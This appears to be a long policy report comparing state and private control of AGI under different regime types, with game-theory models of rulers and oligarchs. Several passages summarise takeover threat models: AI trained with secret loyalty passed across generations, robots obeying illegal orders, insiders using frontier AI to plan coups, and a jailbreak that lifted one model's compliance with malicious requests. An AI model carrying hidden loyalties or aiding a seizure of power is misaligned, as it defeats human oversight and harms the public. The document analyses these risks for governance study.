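# State or private control of AGI: how the risk differs between democracies, autocracies and hybrid regimes

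## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all mental work. Nobody has yet used such a system to hold power, but writers on AI policy already argue over who should have it first. Much of that argument is about whether a government or a company would be more dangerous in control of AGI. The writers usually assume a liberal democracy, which is a country with competitive elections where courts, a legislature and a press also constrain the government. In such a country, a company can sue its government, and the government can regulate or fine the company.

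Most countries do not work like that. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 31 liberal democracies, with 7% of the world's people, among 179 countries at the end of 2025. The United States, where the leading AI companies have their headquarters, was not one of them. So the usual comparison needs redoing for China, Russia, the Gulf monarchies and democracies whose courts and legislatures are losing their power to check the executive.

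### AGI and control

Definitions of AGI differ over how capable and how broad a system must be. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow a scale that rates the two separately. They use its "Expert AGI" level, which means a system that reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults in many different kinds of mental work. For politics, the breadth matters more than the percentile, because governments need clerks, analysts, censors, staff officers and programmers, and large companies need many of the same workers. Any of these people might object, leak or resign, and whoever controls a system that can do nearly all of their desk work needs far fewer of them.

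State control of an AGI means that officials decide how to train it, who may use it and for what. Private control means that a company's owners or managers make those decisions and can refuse the government. Both definitions rest on who decides rather than on who owns, because the owners may not make the decisions that matter. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very powerful AI, starts from the fact that every AGI project must choose a constitution or model specification, the document that sets out how the system should behave. Somebody must also settle the cases that the document leaves unclear, and somebody must have the power to amend it. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, but in a company the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them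 once the AGI is running.

A government can take over these decisions without buying shares in the company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats government control of frontier AI, meaning models at or near the best in the world, as a matter of degree, with one centralised project under direct government command at the extreme end. The US government might reach that point through the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel private companies to accept contracts for the national defence. A company working under such contracts could keep its shareholders and its name while officials chose its customers. A state project may likewise be under private control if an oligarch, a business owner rich enough to influence national politics, has the minister's loyalty and owns the ministry's contractors.

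The public-private line separates state control from private control. It is the legal and practical separation that lets a company refuse its government and survive. A legal right to refuse gives little protection if the government can retaliate in other ways, such as through tax inspections, and a company without that right may still get its way if the government depends on it. The line is hard to see from outside because a company that agrees with its government behaves just like one that cannot refuse, until there is a disagreement. A single refusal, lawsuit or hurried emigration can therefore reveal more than years of cooperation.

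### Four dangers

The first fear about whoever holds AGI is that they will seize power at home, or make permanent the power they already have. Forethought, for example, worries that a chief executive who commands a private AGI would become a de facto dictator. Bullock and colleagues borrow two terms from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe liberty as a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", where the state overpowers society, and an "absent Leviathan", where the state loses the legitimacy and capacity to govern. Bullock and colleagues apply the second term to a rapid spread of AGI into many hands that strengthens actors outside the state, which differs somewhat from a company takeover. In an autocracy, someone has usually seized power already, and the remaining question is whether AGI would make the ruler impossible to remove.

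Repression is a separate danger from entrenchment, though the two often occur together. It covers surveillance, censorship and the punishment of opponents, all of which require labour that AGI could supply. States have police and prisons, which companies mostly lack, so a private holder of AGI matters here chiefly as a supplier that can give the state data and tools or refuse to.

Another risk is aggression abroad. According to Forethought, a project that moves quickly from AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might raise an army very fast, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or sabotage rival AI projects. Forethought calls this speculative, and it depends on progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one place. But even the fear of this could lead countries outside the project to steal the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model),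 cut corners on safety to catch up, or launch a military strike.

The remaining danger is an accident caused by haste or secrecy. A holder might skip tests to stay ahead of a competitor, or guard its work so closely that no outsider notices a fault. Governments are prone to this because of military rivalry and classification, and companies because of market rivalry and trade secrets. The worst such accident is misalignment that nobody catches in time, where an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop it.

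A holder can be safer on one of these counts and worse on another. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares a project run jointly by governments with regulated private enterprise. The joint project is more likely to end up with a monopoly, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment, and government involvement could improve its security against theft. It is also more centralised, which could lead to the concentration and abuse of power. For that reason, the best guess in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* is that centralising development would probably do net harm, though with great uncertainty. Ranking holders overall requires weighting these risks, and a dissident inside a dictatorship may weight them differently from a neighbouring country that fears invasion.

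### Two ways of sorting regimes

A regime type is the set of rules by which rulers gain, keep and lose power. The most widely used yearly classification has four classes and comes from V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts.

A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive and lacks basic freedoms. An electoral autocracy holds these elections, but freedom of expression, freedom of association or the fairness of the vote falls short. An electoral democracy has fair multiparty elections and sufficient freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, protection of civil liberties, and equality before the law. A company relies on these additional protections when it refuses its government, so the separation between state and private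 control can weaken even in a country whose elections remain fair.

A hybrid regime holds real but unfair elections, often with rulers and rich owners sharing power. V-Dem has no separate category for hybrid regimes and classes most of them as electoral autocracies. Hungary was in that category in 2025.

So was Russia. China and the United Arab Emirates were closed autocracies, while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were liberal democracies. Nord and colleagues class the United States as an electoral democracy, after a year in which media freedom and congressional checks on the president declined while elections held steady. They mark that classification with a plus sign because the margin of error is wide enough that the country might still be a liberal democracy.

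V-Dem classifies countries by how democratic they are, not by who rules them, so China, run by a mass party, and the Emirates, run by ruling families, fall into the same class. To classify autocracies by who rules, political scientists mostly follow Barbara Geddes, who separated personalist autocracies, where one person holds power, from single-party autocracies, where a party organisation does, and military ones, where a group of officers does. Monarchies make a fourth class. The distinction matters for AGI because it determines who, if anyone, can overrule the ruler or bring him bad news.

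Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* reports that Carl Henrik Knutsen, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, used the scheme in 2025 to classify Russia as personalist and the Emirates as an absolute monarchy. The table below includes no military autocracies, of which Myanmar is a current example.

| Country | V-Dem class, 2025 | Kind of autocracy |
|---|---|---|
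| United States | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | – |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | – |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | Personalist |
| China | Closed autocracy | Single-party in form, increasingly personalist |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | Absolute monarchy |

Russia is easy to classify. *How Personalist Politics is Changing Democracies* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how Vladimir Putin removed the legislature, the judiciary, regional governments and civil society as checks on his authority, one after another.

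China is harder to place. Knutsen regards it as formally a party dictatorship that has become personalist under Xi Jinping. Susan Shirk had already written in *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) that "personalistic rule is back". But *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?*, an older Good Authority piece, applied an eight-part index of how far power has shifted from the ruling party and the security forces to the leader, and found that Xi had not yet crossed the threshold but was moving closer.

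The Fletcher Forum's *The Personalist Republic of China* argues that Xi has both strengthened one-party rule and subordinated it to himself. That seems the best description of China's regime. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) add in *The Personalist Penalty* that although Putin and Xi have both dismantled institutional checks, Russia's autocracy was never as institutionalised as China's. Findings about single-party and personalist regimes each apply to China only in part.

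The age of the data makes this worse. As Blattman and colleagues note, measures of personalism generally run from 1960 to 2010, so they end before Xi took over the party in 2012. *The Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance Dataset* (Bell 2016), one continuation of Geddes's coding, stopped collecting data in 2021. The *Political Regimes of the World Dataset, v.3.0* (2025) reaches 2024 but uses slightly different classes: absolute monarchy, military rule, party-based rule, personalist rule and oligarchy.

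A fixed regime label also doesn't show gradual change, since a country can keep it for years while the number of people able to restrain its leader shrinks. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that power often gathers around one leader in small steps, in democracies as well as autocracies, and that the process need not end in personalist rule.

### Who holds frontier AI

In December 2026 the strongest AI models belong to private American companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies are some months behind. No other autocracy has a frontier lab, meaning an organisation that trains models at or near the best level in the world.

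China is therefore the only autocracy where researchers can observe how a ruler and domestic labs near the frontier deal with each other. Rulers in Moscow or Abu Dhabi depend for now on decisions made in other countries, whether they buy access to a foreign model, invest in the company that makes it, or run a model whose developer has published the weights. Published weights, however, are difficult to take back once downloaded.

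### The kinds of evidence

All the evidence on the question comes from other technologies or from AI short of AGI. Arguments address AGI most directly, because they start from premises about what it will be able to do and infer how whoever controls it would behave, but nobody can test them yet. Game theorists reason similarly in algebra. They assume a ruler and a business owner who each pursue their own gain, then derive the conditions under which the two share power or turn on each other, so their results are only as reliable as their assumptions.

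Cross-country statistics are based on the actual behaviour of many regimes over decades, but almost all of that behaviour involved armies, factories and newspapers rather than AI.

Legal evidence is more specific. A statute shows what a state may demand of a company, but not how often officials use it or what they do without invoking it. Court records cover cases in which a company has refused. They are plentiful only where a company can sue its government and expect a fair hearing, so they are scarce for the countries where the line between public and private is most in doubt.

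Ownership, contract and investment records list who has a stake, a board seat or a military customer, but the reader still has to guess who would win a dispute. Case histories follow such disputes to the end, for instance those involving Russian oligarchs or Korean industrialists, but there are few of them, and historians tend to write up the dramatic ones. In experiments and audits of AI itself, researchers put the same questions to models from different countries, or check what a company did when a government asked for something. These studies cover today's systems, which are controlled by companies and governments that still need large staffs to get anything done.

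## Arguments about whether a state or a company should hold AGI

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute prompted several writers to argue about who should control very powerful AI, adding to a smaller existing literature. Nearly all of them had the United States in mind, and some of their premises hold only in a country like it.

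### The case for the state

Forethought's note on world government contains the most explicit argument for government control. It starts from the possibility that the first AGI project gets so far ahead that it ends up governing the world in practice. The people running such a project would need institutions suited to political power. Companies lack them, since nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for that purpose. Even if shareholders kept the chief executive in line, the largest shareholders would hold the power, and they probably represent a small fraction of society. Democracy is the best approach to political power that anyone has tried, and governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise that power.

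Forethought adds that the government would probably take over a private project anyway, in haste and without involving its allies. It concludes that the first project should be led by government from the start, preferably by several democracies together. But it claims only that the world-government scenario makes this arrangement more desirable than it would otherwise be, and it leaves all other considerations aside.

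In the same note, however, Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its government starts with far more military power, can monitor the company and can seize it. Only other countries could restrain a government project, by threatening war or withholding components needed to make chips. Moving AGI from a company to a state therefore removes a check, and Forethought relies on democracy and on having several governments in the project to replace it.

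In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in March 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued for state supremacy over AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took the comparison literally. If AI matters as much as nuclear weapons, he argued, a company that builds it and sets conditions on its use is building a power base that could rival the US military, and no government would tolerate that. The company must leave decisions about how AI is used to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy it or remove its chief executive. Thompson insists that this reasoning has nothing to do with belief in American democracy, although he also stresses that voters elect the president and Congress and did not elect Amodei.

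The economics writer Noah Smith agreed with him in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* Smith argues that a state needs a monopoly of force to make laws, defend the country, keep the public safe and carry out the will of the people. This, he says, is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. If only one company had a superintelligence that obeyed it, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth", and if several did, their chief executives would be warlords. Smith thinks it unreasonable to expect any state, democratic or not, to allow this. He sees two options for AI companies, trying to overthrow the state or submitting to it, and recommends the second.

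The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who has for years called for more government oversight of AI, objects that Thompson slides from predicting how powerful people behave to telling everyone else to accept it (Wiblin, 2026). He also doubts that fear of a private superweapon explains what the Pentagon did, because a government with that fear would have written rules for the whole industry, and this one punished a single company over the terms of a contract.

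### The case for companies

Dean Ball drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before leaving the White House. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, which Smith quotes and disputes, he concedes that private firms probably shouldn't impose policy on the military through contracts. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract, but Ball argues that it attacked private property by trying to ruin the company instead, because ownership means little if the owner can neither set terms nor refuse a deal. He also warns against equating democratic control with governmental control. A poll that Wiblin cites gives this some support. Americans were nearly twice as likely to back AI companies restricting military use of their tools as to say the military should use them however it wants.

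In an interview on EconTalk (2026), Ball accepted that the government had a fair point about suppliers who want a say in which wars it fights, but he called the broader analogy between AI and nuclear weapons poor. Elsewhere in the interview, he said AI will be part of how people learn and express themselves. He fears private power less than public power because corporations don't have a monopoly on legitimate violence. His view also depends on the health of the state. He has trouble trusting an unfettered executive with AI today that he might not have had in 1923.

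Ball also proposes an alternative to Smith's choice between overthrow and submission. According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of another interview, he wants the government to supervise AI companies as it supervises banks, examining the whole institution rather than each product. In an emergency, the government could use the Defense Production Act to get priority access to computing power without seizing companies.

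In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping AGI in private hands. One or more companies would develop it, and people and governments all over the world would buy their shares. The host government would regulate these companies and could halt development until they met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise them.

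His main premise is that property law is older and sturdier than any institution governments could invent for AGI at short notice. He also expects rich and powerful shareholders, at home and abroad, to defend the company against seizure because they would lose money. The result would be a dual veto, with the company and the government each able to obstruct the other.

Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership of AGI would be fairer than it sounds. An American national project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts such a project at about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is a rough estimate. The difference is small, but the 0.96 figure generously assumes that every American would have an equal stake in the national project.

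Forethought's paper on merging the Western AGI projects asks whether one project is better than several, not whether a state or a company should hold AGI, and a single project could be private. But its reasons for preferring several projects bear on both questions. Rival developers have the expertise to notice each other's malpractice and a motive to expose it. Competition also pushes them to sell their best systems widely, which gives outsiders some of the power of AI. A government would become more entangled with a single project than with each of many, because there is only one president, with limited attention. The designers of a merged project could write rules to imitate these effects, but later leaders could drop the rules more easily than they could escape competitors.

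Companies are under strong commercial pressure to sell widely. Willison (2026) quotes Ball as saying in June 2026 that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred companies chosen by the US government.

### When voters and courts cannot check the state

The case for state control of AGI usually depends on the unstated assumptions that a stronger state can restrain a company that grows too powerful, and that voters and courts can restrain the state if it abuses its strength. In an autocracy, the state can still restrain the company, but voters can't remove the ruler and judges won't rule against him.

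Without that protection, Forethought's argument for government leadership loses its central premise. Two other premises still apply to autocracies: corporate boards are no better suited to political power there than in democracies, and an autocrat is at least as likely as a president to step in. But these premises only show that companies would govern badly and that the state will end up in control, not that the state would govern better. Forethought does not extend its conclusion to autocracies. It is reluctant to give them much formal power even in an international project, and it wants several governments involved so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian, a check that is missing when a single autocracy has its own AI labs.

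Thompson's prediction also holds in an autocracy, and is probably more certain there because no court will delay the government, but the reason to welcome the outcome no longer applies. Slightly more of Smith's argument still applies. One ruler with a monopoly of force may still be better than several armed companies fighting each other, just as Thomas Hobbes argued that any sovereign is better than none. However, this is an argument for order, and it would apply equally to a company that had already defeated its rivals.

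A different difficulty for Ball's argument is that the worse a government is, the more reason there is to keep AGI out of its hands, but the less chance any company has of doing so. Ball said on EconTalk that large Chinese technology companies have trouble winning trust abroad because everyone knows that their government treats them as military assets. His argument gives people in an autocracy a strong reason to want a company that can refuse the state, but it doesn't show how they could get one.

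This argument matters most in practice in a democracy in decline, where companies can still refuse. Ball takes little comfort from elections there, because anyone can see whether the winner took office, so he expects a government to tamper with elections last. He relies more on the courts, though he admits that the executive has to enforce their rulings.

Bostrom writes that any technologically capable nation could host his model. That seems too optimistic, because a promise not to nationalise a company offers little protection if no judge will enforce it. But some of his other safeguards don't depend on the host country's judges. He borrows them from oil and mining companies that work where the rule of law is weak. The company could keep data centres and model weights abroad, or bring in prominent local business families as co-investors. It could also give a group of foreign countries cryptographic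 keys, so that its data centres would shut down if enough of those countries stopped sending approval.

A ruler might hesitate to seize a company with those defences, but he would have to allow them first, and a ruler who thought AGI could unseat him would have strong reason to refuse. The local families might not protect the company either if he can take away their own fortunes.

Competition between labs is also a weaker safeguard in an autocracy, because companies that answer to the same ruler aren't separate centres of power. They may still compete for customers and make AI cheaper and more widely available. Engineers at one company may also notice faults in another's systems, but the ruler decides whether they can tell anyone.

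### Rulers who no longer need supporters

Even rulers who weren't constrained by elections or courts have depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could end this dependence once it surpasses top human experts in fields such as military strategy, weapons development and hacking.

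A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. In one scenario, a military buys robots during a crisis, and its suppliers train them to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief without specifying which takes priority. The robots then obey some illegal orders.

A company's chief executive could work more secretly. After replacing the company's engineers with obedient AI, he could order it to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass that loyalty on to the next until some of the systems controlled weapons. Finally, a few officials or executives might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into the military's machines.

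Davidson and colleagues say that their account applies whatever the political system. The mechanism seems general, but it would remove a larger share of the remaining checks in an autocracy. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd in a democracy reinforce elections, courts and a free press, while in a dictatorship their refusal may be the only thing that can stop the ruler. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, similarly argues that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers and that powerful AI may remove that need. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and uses the paper to lobby for tighter export controls against them, but the point doesn't depend on its motives.

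This also weakens the Hobbesian case for the state. Hobbes's sovereign could not have governed for long without people willing to obey, but a sovereign with an AI workforce might be able to.

Davidson and colleagues' remedies apply less well outside democracies than their diagnosis does. They describe their analysis of remedies as specific to democracies, though they think many of the principles apply more broadly. They propose training AI systems to follow the law, but an autocrat can change the law. They also propose having AI refuse to help with coups, which in a dictatorship would protect a ruler who had taken power in one. Their proposal to give the legislature its own technical experts to oversee AI projects helps only if the legislature can defy the executive.

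Davidson and colleagues propose buying military AI from several suppliers and letting no one person command enough of it to seize power. These rules might work in some autocracies, where senior members of a ruling party could want them as protection against their own leader. The party members would have to establish the rules before that leader became strong enough to refuse. Davidson and colleagues hope that even very powerful people would accept such limits if they imagined not knowing who would end up in charge, but this may not persuade a dictator who already holds power.

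If a chief executive could use secretly loyal AI to overthrow an autocracy as well as a democracy, an autocrat who understands this will want control of the labs early. Thompson's prediction would then hold for a private lab in a dictatorship long before the lab has built anything like a nuclear weapon.

### The claim that regime type is irrelevant

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (Dickens, 2026) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is likely to lead to a global dictatorship, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state develops it first. In Dickens's view, liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage, and ASI would end that balance because whoever controlled it could defeat all opposition. Suppose that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed ASI and the head of the programme decided to seize power. The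 ASI would defeat the army if the president sent it, and the programme could ignore any law Congress passed.

One commenter replied that this assumes a single winner, whereas dozens of serious developers are working in rival countries. Overwhelming military superiority did not give the United States political control of Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. People inside an organisation that is seizing power may leak, sabotage or defect, and its data centres still need energy and workers from the surrounding country. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* adds that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain lasting dominance while Chinese labs follow so closely.

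These replies are strong while AI still needs people, and weaker afterwards. Employees can defect or commit sabotage, but Davidson and colleagues describe how a leader could do without employees. A lead of a few months is also reassuring only if progress is slow enough for a rival to catch up before the leader uses that lead. Dickens's conclusion therefore follows if AI improves very fast and one group keeps control of it, but nobody yet knows whether either will happen.

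Even if Dickens is right, regime type matters before superintelligence arrives. Dickens allows two exceptions to this argument. AI might progress slowly, with control spread so widely that no new generation could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the ASI might protect liberal democracy and refuse orders to violate people's liberties. The second would probably require laws that open the training process to public audit and make developers train the system to value liberal democracy. Dickens isn't confident that any country will manage this, but a one-party state has no reason to try, and a personal dictator has good reason to train for obedience instead.

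If one project comes to dominate, the number of people with a say in it also matters. Forethought points out that going from one person in charge to a hundred million represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all of humanity adds only about one more. By that measure, whether a functioning democracy or a dictator wins makes an enormous difference, provided the democracy's voters keep their say afterwards.

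### Chinese and American control

The same disagreement came up in a 2026 dispute over how much worse Chinese control of AGI would be than American control. Anthropic called the prospect of Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition. It cited the party's use of facial recognition and mass data collection in Xinjiang, its export of such tools to other autocrats, and the Chinese military's use of commercial AI. It also criticised Chinese labs' safety practices. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and a US government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for American models.

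The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people. It argues that foreigners should ask whether a government is aggressive, and that an autocracy need not be. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum post by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, asks what either government would do for a non-citizen and doubts that the answer obviously favours the US.

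The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. The case against the Chinese party is strong on repression at home, and critics of that case mostly accept this point. Regime type alone is weak evidence of how a government would act abroad, and most of humanity would have no vote under either government. On accidents, test results show that some Chinese labs took fewer precautions with models that are now old, which is evidence about companies as much as about the party. A party determined to keep power also has a selfish reason to stop an AI that nobody controls, though its officials may be afraid to report one.

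Amodei's position is less one-sided than his company's paper. In an essay that The Decoder summarised in January 2026, he asks democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he worries that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". He thereby concedes that the American advantage depends on American institutions and could disappear with them.

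An argument for state control that relies on voters and courts doesn't apply where neither can stop the ruler. Reasoning alone can establish this, but not how many supporters a given ruler still has to keep content, or how often companies that could refuse their government do so. Ball and Smith disagree partly because they guess differently about such things, and their guesses can be tested against evidence from existing regimes and companies.

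## Game-theory models of rulers and business owners

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of the bargain between a ruler and the people he depends on. They did not have AI in mind, but their models specify exactly how much a ruler has to give the people who could remove him, a quantity that arguments about AGI leave vague.

### Two oligarchs and a ruler

The economists Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin (2009) ask in *Dictators and oligarchs* why rich owners often lack secure property rights when all of them would gain from having them. They were thinking partly of Russia, where most oligarchs backed Vladimir Putin for president and several later lost their companies. A draft of the paper (Guriev and Sonin, 2007) gives the full algebra.

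In each period, two oligarchs, A and B, choose whether to produce or to prey on each other, for example by bribing a judge to hand over the other's factory. Guriev and Sonin use letters for the payoffs, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Each pair lists A's payoff first.

| | B produces | B preys |
|---|---|---|
| A produces | 4, 4 | 0, 7 |
| A preys | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B produces, A gets 7 by preying and 4 by producing. If B preys, A gets 2 by preying and nothing by producing. A therefore preys whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever each player's payoffs rank in this order, from lowest to highest: producing while the other preys, both preying, both producing, and preying while the other produces.

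A ruler can end the preying by enforcing property rights, which costs him 1. The three then share 8 − 1 = 7 instead of 4, a gain of 3. In general the gain from enforcement is 2P − 2r − c, where P is the payoff when both produce, r the payoff when both prey and c the cost of enforcement. Guriev and Sonin assume that the gain is positive but no larger than R − r, where R is the payoff from preying on a producer. In the example that limit is 7 − 2 = 5. If the gain were above the limit, every ruler would enforce property rights, and if it were negative, no ruler would.

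The ruler and the oligarchs bargain over whether he enforces and what each oligarch pays him. Either the ruler or one of the oligarchs makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and how often each makes the offer measures their bargaining power. A deal lasts one period, and nobody can enforce a promise about the next period.

Suppose the ruler is weak, so either oligarch alone can remove him. If he prevents preying and both oligarchs produce, A can remove him and prey on B, who is still producing, for a payoff of 7. To keep both from doing this, the ruler would have to leave each at least 7, or 14 in total, but there is only 7 to share. So a weak ruler lets the preying continue, and each oligarch gets 2.

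A strong ruler falls only if both oligarchs turn on him, so he needs to satisfy just one of them. If he fell, the oligarchs would go back to preying on each other and get 2 each, so leaving A with 2 is enough to keep him loyal. The ruler takes 2 of A's 4 and all 4 of B's, pays 1 for enforcement and keeps 5. Without enforcement, each oligarch would have only 2, and the ruler could take only B's. He therefore protects the oligarchs from each other, but he also expropriates B while A stays loyal.

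A ruler can't promise both to protect others from an oligarch and to refrain from robbing that oligarch. If the oligarch can remove the ruler on his own, he is safe from the ruler, but the ruler also can't stop him from preying on others. A ruler strong enough to stop the oligarch can also rob him, provided somebody else stays loyal to the ruler.

Knowing this, the oligarchs choose a strong ruler, if replacing a ruler costs nothing, only when the gain from enforcement is at least r(1 − b)/b, where b is their joint share of the bargaining power. With the numbers above, b must be at least 40%. At 30%, an oligarch averages 1.75 per period under a strong ruler but is certain of 2 under a weak one. The oligarchs therefore choose the weak ruler and share 4, although a strong one would raise the total to 7.

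A foreign threat that makes everyone poorer favours the strong ruler, because the oligarchs have less to lose from expropriation while the gain from enforcement stays the same. A larger number of oligarchs also favours him. If any two of them can remove the ruler, he can safely rob only one, so each oligarch's risk of being robbed falls as their number grows.

### Why a strong ruler stays

Oligarchs who have chosen a weak ruler can replace him with a strong one if conditions change, but they can't later replace the strong ruler with a weak one. Suppose again that they hold 30% of the bargaining power and would both prefer a weak ruler. If A moves against the strong ruler, B can expect 2 per period from joining in. But if the ruler survives, he and B together expect 5.25 per period, an average of 3.5 for him and 1.75 for B. He can therefore offer B more than A can and still be better off than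 if he were removed. Each oligarch can work out that the ruler would win over the other, so neither tries to remove him.

In Guriev and Sonin's model, the oligarchs need a strong ruler because they can't cooperate, and he stays in power for the same reason. Guriev and Sonin conclude that owners in a volatile economy will often accept a weak ruler, even when a strong one would be better on average, because that keeps their options open. The technology that might lead to AGI is volatile, which gives AI owners a reason to be wary of asking the state to settle their disputes. But they may not have a choice. The model assumes that oligarchs appoint the ruler, whereas in China the party was in power long before the AI companies existed.

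Guriev and Sonin also rule out some ways a ruler might make his promises believable. In their model, he cannot build a reputation for restraint, no outsider can enforce his promises, and the oligarchs hold nothing of his as security. A real ruler who wants investment next year may show more restraint than the one in the model.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory models a whole political system instead of two oligarchs. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues describe any regime by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in power. The coalition is around half of the selectorate in a democracy and a tiny fraction of it in a personal autocracy.

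*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) gives a short version of the mathematics. Suppose that a ruler has revenue of 100, a selectorate of 1,000 people and a winning coalition of 100. A challenger could promise 1 to each of his own 100 supporters. But once in power he would pick the 100 people he liked best out of the whole 1,000, so somebody who defects to him has only a 10% chance of being among them, and the promise is worth only 0.1. The ruler can therefore keep his coalition loyal by paying each member 0.1, which costs him 10 and leaves him 90.

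With a coalition of 500 he would still pay 0.1 each and would keep 50. With a coalition of 10 he would keep 99. In general the ruler keeps the share 1 − W/S, where W is the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate. A ruler can get richer either by needing fewer supporters or by widening the pool of people who could replace them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that a leader with a large coalition can't afford to buy every member's support with private payments and has to rely more on good public policy.

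Early statistical support for the theory weakened once critics controlled for democracy. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) used V-Dem data to build a better measure, which generally explained 30 measures of government policy better than eight standard indicators of regime type. The theory still considers only the number of supporters, although ten generals who trust each other may restrain a ruler more than a hundred who don't.

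### Why autocrats cannot bind themselves

A ruler needs less help once he has power than he did to win it, so he is tempted to cheat the people who helped him. They know this in advance and may refuse to help. Courts can hold a democratic leader to some of his promises, but nobody can hold an autocrat to his. Political scientists call this inability to make binding promises the commitment problem.

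The economist Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a ruler who needs captains to help him fight off occasional challengers. Myerson calls a leader absolute if no captain ever learns how the leader treats the other captains. Such a leader can cheat a few captains without alarming the rest. If the captains meet at a court, a leader who cheats one captain can lose the support of them all.

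In Myerson's numerical example, the state yields an income of 90. An absolute leader can't credibly recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains, while a leader whose court can immediately depose him can recruit against rivals with up to 38. When leaders with such courts compete, each ends up with 30 captains and pays them a combined 75 of the 90. An ambitious leader is therefore better off with a court that could depose him. Myerson treats tyrants like Stalin, who terrorised their own courtiers, as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them.

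In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik (2009) are less confident in courts and councils. They accept that regular meetings make it harder for a ruler to lie to his allies, but argue that the meetings help only if the allies could overthrow him. Suppose a government needs the backing of people who hold 60% of the power in a country. A ruler who holds 10% must recruit allies who hold another 50%, and he falls if two-fifths of them defect. If he holds 30%, two-thirds of his allies must defect to bring him down, and if he holds 40%, all of them must. If he holds more than 60%, he needs no allies.

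Their main example is the Soviet Politburo. Its written rules hardly changed under Stalin, but after the purges of 1936–38 he decided who attended, when they met and what they discussed. Between 1950 and 1952, when his health was failing and he was often away from Moscow, the other members met without him about 40 times a year and set up committees with clear rules. This is one well-chosen case, but it fits their view better than Myerson's, because the institution already existed and started to work when the ruler grew weaker.

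Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models how a ruler uses his office to gather more power at his allies' expense. The allies can only threaten a coup, and because they see only part of what he does, they may wait too long to stage one.

### Adding AGI to the models

Guriev and Sonin did not model AGI, so what follows is this report's inference from their set-up. Each case starts with the strong ruler in the worked example and changes one assumption. The table shows what everyone gets in a single period when the ruler makes the offer and replacing him costs nothing.

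| Change | Favoured oligarch | Other oligarch | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| An oligarch's AGI makes him ten times as productive | 2 | 0 | 41 |
| An oligarch's AGI lets him remove the ruler alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The ruler's AGI makes enforcement free | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| The ruler needs neither oligarch | 0 | 0 | 7 |

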